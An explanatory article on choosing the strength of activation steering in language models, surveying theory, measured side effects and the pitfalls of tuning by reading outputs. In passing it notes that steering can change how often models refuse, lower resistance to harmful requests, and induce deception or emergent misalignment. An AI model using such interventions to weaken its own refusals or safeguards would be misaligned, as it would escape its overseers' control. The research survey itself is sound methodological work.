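# Choosing the strength of a model intervention by reading its outputs, and the risk of overfitting to impressions

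## What does the strength of an intervention set?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as politeness or readiness to refuse requests, and pushes the activations along it. The strength of the intervention, written α, sets how far to push. Papers also call this strength a coefficient, scale, multiplier or dose.

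Researchers have used steering to change how often models refuse, flatter the user or make things up, without retraining them. The method takes little compute and only a few lines of code, but it requires choosing a value for the steering strength, α.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

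To make a prediction, a language model passes each token through a stack of layers, which are successive rounds of computation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers. At every layer, it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for each token, and these lists are its activations. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them, so the activations work like a running total. This makes steering easy, because anyone with access to the model's internals can add another list partway up the stack, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation.

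### From two sets of prompts to one vector

The direction usually comes from comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates the standard method, called difference of means, with a vector for safe coding. Researchers run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through the model and record the activations at one layer. They then average each set and subtract the malicious average from the safe one to get the steering vector, v. An earlier version, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Averaging helps because each prompt has a topic and a wording as well as the trait of interest, and most of the variation in topic and wording cancels out over a few hundred examples.

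Applying the vector takes one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces it.

Suppose a model had only two numbers in each activation. Two polite prompts give (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (3, 2). Two rude ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (2, 1). On a new prompt the model computes h = (1, 3). Steering changes this to (3, 4) with α = 1 and to (2, 3.5) with α = 0.5. A negative α pushes toward rudeness, and α = −1 gives (−1, 2). At α = 10 the result is (21, 13), and the push is about seven times as long as the original activation. The result then depends little on what h encoded about the prompt, which gives a rough idea of why text becomes incoherent at high strength.

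### Features, adding and clamping

Sparse autoencoders are another source of directions. Each is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations as sums of a few components from a very large set. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total activity of the components, and the second penalty keeps most components at zero. Each component, or feature, has its own direction, and many match a concept people can recognise.

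In the best-known example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, as described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.

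A researcher can steer with such a feature by putting its direction in the place of v in the formula above. The alternative is clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a set value. As *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, describes it, the researcher sets the feature to α times the highest activation on record for it, rebuilds the model's activation from the features, and adds back whatever part the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. Since the rebuilding step only sums directions, all of this reduces to

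h ← h + (αm − z)d

where d is the feature's direction, m its highest recorded activation and z its activation at that moment. Take m = 5 and α = 2, so that the target is 10. Where the feature is silent, clamping adds 10d. Where it already stands at 4, clamping adds 6d. Plain addition would push equally hard in both places.

The strength of clamping is expressed as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. (Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the same effect in plain language.) They used smaller multiples for other features, five for one on transport infrastructure and three for one on errors in code.

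The effect of α also differs between clamping and adding. In *AxBench*, clamping did worse than adding on average, though it did much better on a model with nine billion weights than on one with two billion. Unexpectedly, small clamped values had much the same effect as large ones. Papers also disagree about how well features work as steering directions. *AxBench* found that simple baselines beat them, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features can outperform the baselines.

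### Units of strength

A reader who sees "α = 10" in a paper knows almost nothing about how strong the intervention was. The added vector's length is α times the length of v, and its effect depends on the length of the activation it is added to. Both lengths, each measured as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, vary enormously.

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured the typical activation size at the layer where they steered each of four open models. The last two columns below are calculated by division.

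| Model | Layer | Typical activation size | A push of size 10, as a share of it | Push that makes up 10% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 28 | 267.1 | 3.7% | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 9.4 | 106% | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 10.4 | 96% | 1.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 of 42 | 403.3 | 2.5% | 40.3 |

So a push that has almost no effect on Gemma is larger than the whole activation in Llama. Bhandari and Wade left Gemma out of their sentiment experiment for this reason, since it needed a range of strengths roughly ten times as wide as the other models did.

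The steering vectors also differ in size between models. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), their length peaked above 10,000 in Gemma-3 and near 1,150 in Qwen-3, and stayed below 25 in Llama-3.2, although the three models' activations have similar numbers of entries. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that activations grow from layer to layer in Gemma 2 2B, and attributes the different effects of the same coefficient at different layers to this growth.

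Even the format in which a researcher stores a model can change the strength an intervention needs. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, steered moral judgments with a strength of α = 60 in Qwen and α = 2 in Llama, and got the same kind of effect in the two models. Both values were about 14% of the typical size of the model's activations. Shi attributes the higher value in Qwen to compressing the weights to four bits, which raised the typical activation size from about 50 to about 430. In an uncompressed Qwen, an α of about 7 would be equivalent.

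An intervention that is too weak can produce a false negative. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) took a strength that steered an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it unchanged to Gemma-3-4B. The intervention changed 13 of 1,624 answers, about as many as the 12 changed by a random direction. The strength was too low to have an effect, but a reader who didn't know that would conclude that Gemma resists this kind of steering. When the strength was rescaled to Gemma's own activations, the intervention changed 118 answers and produced the predicted ordering of results.

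Papers usually report intervention strength α in raw units, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out. That paper and a growing number of others remedy this by stating strength as a share of typical activation size. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports a relative strength η next to every α, where η is the size of the push divided by the average activation size at that layer. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) use a similar measure in *Echoes of Deeds*, where η = 0.10 means a push of about 10% of typical activation size.

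These shares can be fractions of different quantities. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) rescales the push at each token to that token's own activation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) scales each vector to the length of the mean activation, which is generally shorter than the mean length of the activations. The clinical study's rescaled dose of 0.55 is a fraction of the typical difference between groups of clinical concepts, so it isn't comparable with La Cava and Tagarelli's 0.10. Expressing strength as a share also doesn't determine which share to use. Raj found that η helps in comparing settings across models but still had to select a setting for each model separately.

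### The choices that come with α

Researchers choose the prompts that define the vector before they choose a strength, because the prompts determine what the intervention steers toward. For a given trait, the comparison set can contain either examples of its opposite or unrelated text, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat these as two distinct constructions. La Cava and Tagarelli built their vector by contrasting stories of good conduct with neutral ones, using no stories of bad conduct, and then subtracted it to steer toward selfish choices.

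Raj also searched for the best layer, first testing every layer at α = −1 and α = +1, then testing nine strengths at each layer in a nine-layer window around the best one. This led to layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 and layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. The layer selected this way depends on which strengths were tested, so the choice of layer is hard to separate from the choice of strength.

The choice of token positions makes a large difference. Shi adds the vector only at the last token of the prompt, La Cava and Tagarelli add it at every token of the prompt, and Raj adds it from the start of the answer onward. Bhandari and Wade tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed flat over the entire range of α when they steered only the last position, but fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered all positions.

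Finally, the sampling temperature controls how readily the model picks a less likely token. At a temperature above zero, the same prompt and the same α can yield different text on each run, so the text a reader sees is partly due to chance. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) fixed α at 5 and the temperature at 0.7 and steered only during generation, and its α value is meaningful only in combination with those other settings.

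### Judging a setting

The target effect is the change in behaviour the researcher wants. Raj measures it as the rise in the probability the model assigns to the answer showing the behaviour. Anything else the intervention changes is a side effect, such as lost accuracy or a shift in an unrelated trait. In La Cava and Tagarelli's experiments, steering at 10% lowered scores on standard benchmarks by 0.92% on average, and steering at the strength they had picked for each model lowered them by 2.31%. Random directions at the 10% setting lowered scores by 0.95%, so any push of that size seems to cause a similar loss. Coherence means that the output is still readable, sensible text.

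Either a person or an LLM judge scores the outputs. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs. In the study with α fixed at 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated, from 1 to 5, whether the steered text related differently to the feature's concept than the unsteered text did. A 3 meant no difference, and a 4 or 5 counted as success.

Careful studies also divide their examples into a tuning set, which many papers call a validation set, for choosing settings, and a test set used only to measure the final choice. La Cava and Tagarelli had 360 pairs, each with a personal history and a decision. They used 180 to build the vector, 60 to choose the layer and the strength, and 120 for the final measurement.

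None of this gives a value for α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of steering strength, note that researchers have many methods for picking a direction but understand much less about how far to move along it. In their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as α grows and then falls, but the peak is at a different α for each context, so the theory gives no single number to use. Turner and colleagues tuned both strength and layer, and their only guidance on strength was that it is typically below 15. In practice, a researcher tries several values, reads the outputs from each, and chooses one. If those same outputs are then used as evidence that the steering works, the evidence is not independent of the choice.

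## Why does steering work only within a limited range of strengths?

When researchers raise α step by step, the output usually barely changes at first, then shows the trait, and at higher values becomes repetitive, strays from the prompt and finally stops making sense. Much of this follows from how a model turns activations into probabilities, as an example with three tokens shows.

### An example with three tokens

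In its last step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It converts the logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token's probability therefore depends on all the other scores as well as its own.

Suppose the vocabulary has only the tokens "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic", and a prompt gives them logits of 2, 0 and 0. A steering vector for joy adds 0, 1 and 2 to these logits for each unit of α. The probabilities are then:

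| α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each increase in the steering strength α raises the score of "happy", but the word's probability rises only until α = 1. Beyond that point, "happy" loses more probability to "ecstatic" than it gains from "fine". At α = 4 the model would pick "ecstatic" 98 times out of 100, and if the same happened at every position, it would keep repeating that word.

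The exact rule is that a token's probability p changes with α at the rate

p × (M − average M)

where M is the amount that one unit of α adds to the token's logit, and the average weights each token by its current probability. Without steering, the average in the example is 0.107 × 1 + 0.107 × 2, or about 0.32. "Happy" has an M of 1, which is above the average, so it gains. At α = 1 the average has reached 1 and "happy" is at its peak. At α = 2 the average is 1.68 and "happy" is in decline.

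### From three tokens to a whole vocabulary

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this rule holds for a vocabulary of any size in their simplified model. There, M measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much likelier a token is after the positive contexts used to build the steering vector than after the negative ones. The average of M can only rise as α grows, because its rate of change is a variance, which is never negative. A token's probability therefore peaks once, when the average passes the token's own M. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M ("ecstatic" in the example), whose probability keeps rising because the average never exceeds their M, and those with the lowest ("fine"), whose probability falls throughout.

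Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than the ones that belong to it. In the simplified model, every target token has a positive M and every other token has an M of zero or below, so the rising average reaches the off-target tokens first. Some may already be declining at α = 0. Words that fit the concept only loosely also peak before those that fit it well. In the example, a rare fourth token with an M of 0.5 would peak at about α = 0.34, well before "happy". Over some range of α, unrelated words are therefore becoming less likely while the model still has several suitable words to choose from. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this range the sweet spot.

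The position of the peak depends on the prompt, because the average starts from the probabilities the prompt produces. Suppose a second prompt makes "fine" more likely, with a logit of 4. "Happy" now peaks at α = 2. At α = 1, "ecstatic" has a probability of 0.11, compared with 0.42 for the first prompt, so the same vector at the same strength has a much smaller effect on the second prompt.

The theory also covers the damage. Its measure is cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually came next in some body of text, so that higher values mean worse prediction. Close to α = 0, the increase is

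½ × (variance of M) × α²

with the variance averaged over contexts. Since there is no term in α alone, weak steering costs almost nothing, but doubling a weak push makes it about four times as costly. In the three-token example, if the unsteered probabilities are taken as the truth, the loss is about 0.002 at α = 0.1, 0.009 at α = 0.2 and 0.30 at α = 1.

At very large α, the simplified model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. Real transformers, the networks behind current language models, behave slightly differently because they rescale the final activation to a standard size before computing the logits. Once αv is much larger than the rest of the activation, the rescaled activation depends only on the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, with steering at every token position, the logits approach fixed values that no longer depend on the prompt,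 so cross-entropy levels off.

### How well the theory fits real models

The proofs about peaks rely on strong assumptions. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the context affects the next token only through that concept. The model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. It has no attention or normalisation. Instead, training assigns each context its own list of numbers, which a single matrix turns into logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

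They therefore tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with nine million weights to Qwen 3 with eight billion, and on twelve concepts that included joy, evil, lying and mathematics. Token probabilities rose, peaked and fell across the models. The test tracked the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200, so some rise was almost guaranteed, and the fall after the peak is more informative. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around α = 0 in all the models and flat at large α.

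The theory was less accurate about how often the concept appears in generated text, which it predicts will rise along an S-shaped curve as steering gets stronger. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength and had an LLM judge whether the concept was present. They found the prediction "more often true than false". At some layers and strengths, a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated. Steering at early layers gave the worst match, and the tokens that became more likely there often had little to do with the concept. The theory therefore works well for single tokens and overall prediction, but less well for the concept's presence in the text, which is what researchers usually want to control. Its practical use so far is to narrow the search for α.

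### Traits and text quality in whole answers

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours: personality traits, personas such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, misaligned behaviour such as deception, formatting styles, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They derived each steering vector from 200 examples and applied it at layer 15, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored whole answers from 0 to 100 for expression of the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

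Trait expression rose with the coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient grew and came close to zero at the top of the range. A researcher who picks the strength with the highest trait score therefore gives up some coherence and relevance.

A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, did better with stronger steering. For the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the text collapsed. The gap between the positive and negative activations had no detectable relation to how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045 over the 50 behaviours).

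The paper is less reliable on which kinds of behaviour steer best. It reports that personas and formatting styles scored highest in the coefficient search, while personality and misalignment peaked lower. In its comparison with prompting, however, personality traits average 90.8 and personas only 67.1. Public figures come last in both. The experiments also used only one model and one layer, and Bas and Novak warn that the judge may have rewarded caricature.

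This finding appears to conflict with the S-shaped curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which the concept never declines. The difference in scoring probably explains much of the conflict. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so "ecstatic ecstatic ecstatic" would count as joy. Bas and Novak's judge used a detailed rubric for each trait, and a string of repeated words is a poor example of how an extravert or a pirate would answer. If that is right, the trait declines at high strength because the text becomes incoherent.

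*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using a matched pair of answers to each question, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite. The ratio of their probabilities measures the model's preference, and their sum measures what the paper calls utility, the ability to give a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose the probabilities start at 0.3 and 0.1, and strong steering changes them to 0.03 and 0.001. The preference has risen from 3:1 to 30:1, while the chance of getting either answer has dropped from 40% to about 3%.

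In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference, measured as the logarithm of this ratio, rose in a nearly straight line with strength and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength, stayed near that level over a narrow range and then declined. Xu and colleagues got similar curves when they changed the weights by fine-tuning and scaled the change up or down, so the limit isn't specific to steering vectors. To explain it, they assume that the activations of ordinary text occupy a small region of the available space and that the later layers can't process activations far outside it. Curves derived from this assumption fit the measurements closely, which makes the explanation plausible, but other explanations could produce curves of the same shape.

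### The range Anthropic found on Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known measurement of a usable range for sparse autoencoder features is in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political views, at nine factors between −20 and 20, a span they describe as arbitrary. They measured capability by accuracy on MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, which they estimated from ten sampled answers per question. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. The researchers were surprised that this range was the same for all 29 features.

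This looks like weak evidence against the idea that the range varies with the behaviour. All the features came from one model and one autoencoder. Testing nine factors locates the edges of the range only roughly, and the researchers point out that ten samples per question leave enough noise to hide a small loss. Capability also sets only the upper limit. A factor of 2 can leave MMLU scores unchanged because it does nothing, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the factor is large enough to produce the target effect.

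Inside the range, the features changed things they had no obvious connection with. As the steering factor for a "gender bias awareness" feature went from −5 to 5, the gender bias score on a standard test rose by 10% and the age bias score rose by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic's researchers had identified the features by the text that activates them, but that text did not reliably predict the effects of turning the features up.

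Reading the output would not reveal any of this. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives samples for the gender feature with the prompt "I asked the nurse a question, and". At factor 0 the model gives several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At 5 it writes that the nurse "answered politely", uses "she", and adds a reasonable note about the history of the profession. At 12 its output is no longer about the nurse and rambles about men in elementary teaching. A reader comparing the three would reject 12 and could easily accept 5, even though the age bias score had gone up at that factor.

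### Later measurements of the cost

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at its default strength. Given a request such as "be funny", Auto Steer picks suitable features and sets their values. The researchers applied it to 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, asked the models to reason before answering, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also put the request in the prompt.

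| Model | Method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

The averages combine behaviours with very different results. On the smaller model, steering toward conciseness left accuracy at 60.8%, but steering toward an educational style cut it to 24.7%. Some of the loss comes from formatting, since a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. Sprejer and colleagues tested only one strength, so we don't know whether a lower strength would have kept most of the behaviour with less loss of accuracy. Their results do show that a vendor's default can lie well outside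 the usable range, and further outside for one model than for another.

In their data, the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was only about 0.30. Incoherent answers were usually wrong and coherent ones were right more often, but a reader could not assume that a fluent answer was correct.

Coherence can drop steeply at the edge of the range. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that added vectors at the first sixteen layers of Qwen3.5-27B and scored 313 responses at each strength. All 313 passed the coherence threshold at α = 1, but only 63 did at α = 3 and only 4 at α = 5. A researcher who tried only α = 1 and α = 5 would know that the limit existed but have little idea where it was. Steering at so many layers at once probably makes the drop steeper than it would be at one layer.

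Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, made the widest comparison, with 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. For every method with an adjustable strength, they measured the target effect and eleven side effects at a range of strengths. The side effects, which included losses in fluency, mathematics and general knowledge, and changes in bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, generally grew with the target effect. No steering method exceeded a well-written prompt's target effect without causing more side effects overall. Methods that trained their intervention tended to do better than simple directions such as the difference of means, so the width of the usable range depends partly on the quality of the vector.

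Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tests. This is consistent with the theorem that steering always makes prediction worse, because the theorem concerns average prediction over the training text, and a model can get worse at that while getting better at a particular test. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector's direction, the gains disappeared or turned into losses, so the improvements came from what the vector contained, not from just any small push.

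The same study shows that a change of prompts can shift the range of strengths that work. On the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector at a fixed strength raised concept expression by 0.31 points, on a scale from 0 to 2, both for instructions in English and for instructions in four other languages. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. Checking only concept expression would have missed the larger losses in the other languages.

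### Side effects in text that reads well

Most of these studies include strengths at which the text is visibly damaged. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) deliberately excluded such strengths in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. For each behaviour, they found the widest range of strengths that caused no degeneration in the output. The width of this range differed between behaviours and between models. They then sampled responses to 96 prompts at five strengths within the range, and an LLM judge scored each response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

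Ong and colleagues found a statistically significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 unintended changes for each behaviour they steered. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range, whereas random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. Some of the links were unexpected. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Over half the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse. A researcher might notice this pattern, but about half of the significant side effects stayed largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed it.

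A shift of a quarter of a point on a four-point scale is far too small to see in a handful of outputs, especially for someone checking them for a different trait. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) similarly observes that researchers usually discover the side effects of steering a feature only by steering on many inputs and measuring what changed.

The upper limit of the range is easier to find because broken text is obvious, but researchers have to find it again for each model and behaviour, and for prompts unlike those already tried. Fluent output can rule out a strength that is far too high, but it is poor evidence that the model's accuracy, biases or other habits are unchanged.

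## How do researchers choose a strength by reading outputs, and what can reading show?

Researchers usually choose a strength in a few minutes. A researcher picks a steering vector and a layer, sets α to a value that has worked before, and reads a handful of completions. If they look like the model's ordinary text, the researcher raises α until the trait shows. If the text starts to repeat itself or stops making sense, the researcher lowers α. The researcher then reports the setting with the most convincing outputs in the paper.

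The researcher also decides which prompts to try, how many outputs to read at each strength, how obvious the trait has to be, and when to stop. These decisions are forking paths, meaning the researcher could have made them differently if the outputs had looked different. Readers can't see them in a paper that reports only the final α. The 2023 work on GPT-2-XL is a useful case because the researchers disclosed much more.

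### A few minutes per vector on GPT-2-XL

OpenAI released GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers, in 2019. Turner and colleagues gave it the prompt "I hate you because" and added the "Love" minus "Hate" vector at a strength of +5. The model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Without steering, it continued with an insult.

They built other vectors the same way, and later tried several of them on Llama-1-13B, a larger model from Meta, with the layer and the strength unchanged:

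| Steering vector | Layer | α | Result on GPT-2-XL | Same effect on Llama-1-13B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | +5 | Affection after a hateful prompt | Yes |
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | +15 | Compliments after a threatening prompt | Yes |
| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | +10 | Insults | No |
| Eiffel Tower in Rome − in France | 24 | +10 | Visitors to the tower go to the Vatican | No |
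| Never − always talking about people getting hurt | 15 | +4 | A story avoids describing an injury | No |

Turner and colleagues chose the strengths with what they call a simple grid search, usually over values from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. They say they don't have complete statistics for it. Most of the prompt pairs took them less than ten minutes to find, and Turner got several of the striking results in the first hour of using the technique. Strengths and layers carried over fairly well between similar vectors in the same model, so the team didn't repeat the search every time.

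Some of the steering vectors were much larger than the activations they were added to. At a strength of +10, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long. The output probably stayed coherent because the team steered only the first few tokens of the prompt. Steering the last token reliably broke the syntax.

The team also published failures. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced more insults. A vector meant to make the model follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced gibberish. The team searched for an hour and didn't find a vector that would make the model speak French. "Anger" minus "Calm" still gave readable text at +2,000, while a wedding vector at the same layer wrecked the grammar at +100, and the researchers said they didn't know why. Anyone who lowers α when the text breaks is relying on a boundary between readable and broken text, and that boundary was at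 very different strengths for these two vectors.

### The cherry-picking policy

Cherry-picking means showing favourable examples and leaving out the others. Turner and colleagues did some and disclosed how much. For each demonstration, they generated three completions with steering and three without, then printed the pair they found most compelling. They dropped one of their 12 vectors because its first three completions were unusually unimpressive. A public notebook shows all three pairs for the other 11. For the "I hate you because" example, they picked from 30 completions because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity.

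With these numbers, a reader can estimate how much the selection matters. If a vector works on 30% of completions, the best of three will show the effect about 66% of the time, and the best of 30 almost always will. Choosing pairs adds to the effect of selection, because a pair can be compelling even when the steered text is ordinary, if the unsteered text happens to be especially nasty.

Under the same policy, the researchers fixed their sampling settings before the experiments and used one seed, the number that determines a run's random draws. After collecting everything else, they checked that the demonstrations held up on two more seeds. One of their settings later looked odd to them, so they had an outside researcher, who didn't know their settings, find good ones for the unsteered model. They then reran every demonstration with those settings, and all of them reproduced, "subjectively,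 more impressively".

These precautions make it unlikely that the demonstrations were lucky samples, but they don't test the choice of strength. The reruns used the α values that the team had already picked, and the same people judged the results by reading them. The original settings also penalized tokens that had already appeared in the text. Repetition is one of the main signs that a strength is too high, so penalizing it lets a reader raise the strength further before noticing a problem.

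### What the team measured

Besides giving examples, Turner and colleagues measured how well GPT-2-XL predicted text from 300,000 web documents, half of them related to weddings, with and without a wedding vector. The vector improved prediction on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on other sentences. In another test, the model completed the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". With steering at the best layer, over 90% of completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. They had chosen the prompt to give the model an opening to bring up weddings, so the 90% figure is for favourable conditions. On a set of factual questions, the vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top guesses.

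Most of these measurements on GPT-2-XL used a strength of 1 or 2, while most of the demonstrations used strengths from 4 to 15. The evidence that steering leaves the model intact therefore comes from lower strengths than the impressive demonstrations used. When the researchers varied the strength of the wedding vector at layer 16, they found that strengths above 3 began to degrade the model, and they acknowledged that some of their demonstrations had probably degraded it too.

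Tests of the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on larger models show some of what the original example leaves out. Llama-3-8B had to continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the rate at which it turned negative reviews positive from 41.7% to 66.9%. The effect was large, but steering still failed on a third of the reviews and made the continuations less fluent and less relevant to the review. When the task was to avoid toxic text, the same vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108, a statistically significant difference but one too small to notice by reading a few completions.

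In one more comparison, reading the outputs and measuring the effect led to different conclusions. The team added a random vector of the same length as the anger vector, at a strength of 1, and saw little change when they read the results over many runs. But when they measured how far each vector shifted the model's next-token probabilities over dozens of prompts, the random vector shifted them more. A reader can easily miss a change that has no theme, even when it is larger than a change they would notice because it has one, such as anger.

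### The Golden Gate demonstration

In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Most of its other replies also mentioned the bridge, even when it wasn't relevant.

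The announcement doesn't give the strength of the public version or explain how Anthropic chose it. The strength may have been close to the ten times maximum that Templeton and colleagues used. Whatever it was, it suited a demonstration, which needs an effect that any visitor will notice within a minute. But a model that brings up a bridge in most conversations is no use as an assistant. Two people could agree on what the same outputs contain and still pick different strengths because they want the model for different things.

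A high strength can also mislead people about the feature. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an independent critique, accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activation. But it objects that Anthropic's own automated metric rates a typical text where the feature is active as irrelevant to the bridge. The critique compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". If the critique is right, the demonstration shows what the direction does at an extreme, but not the feature's ordinary role in the model.

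### Experience as a justification

Taimeskhanov and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the choice of strength "remains largely heuristic". They suggest first finding the largest α at which the output does not clearly degenerate, then searching below it for the value that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of prediction quality within a set limit. Reading outputs is a reasonable way to find the upper bound, but the second step requires measuring both the concept's presence and the loss of prediction quality.

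*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a rule for part of the choice of strength. The researchers steer each tuning example at α = 15 and lower α by one until the output stops repeating itself. They then use the average of the resulting values on the test set. They chose the starting value of 15 "empirically", because higher values often caused repetition.

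The rule is easier to reproduce than a choice based on personal taste, but the average can be too high for some examples. Suppose three examples stop repeating at strengths of 15, 14 and 10. The average is 13, and at that strength the third example will probably repeat again. The rule also treats the highest strength without repetition as the best one, but other kinds of damage can start at lower strengths.

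In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's researchers screened 1,000 features at a strength of 0.4 times the typical activation size, which they described as a good compromise "in our experience". They kept the 40 features with the strongest effect, then tuned a strength for each, with a limit on incoherent answers. The initial choice of 0.4 could matter more than the later tuning, because a feature that needed 0.6 to show its effect would already have been removed.

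### The best case for reading

Olah and Jermyn defend reading in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, arguing that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is too young to rely mainly on numbers. They point out that a summary statistic hides most of what is in the data. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted.

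A researcher in a new field can define a metric and measure it carefully without ever establishing that it tracks the property of interest, whereas people in a mature field know what the standard measurements mean and where they fail. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own group, which had tried a new penalty for training sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the researchers later inspected the features, they found that the statistics were misleading.

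They also point out that a single number works best for deciding between a few known hypotheses. Someone in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy could not have tested for nuclear fusion, because nobody had thought of it. In early research, scientists have to find out which hypotheses are worth testing, and for that they need detailed observations.

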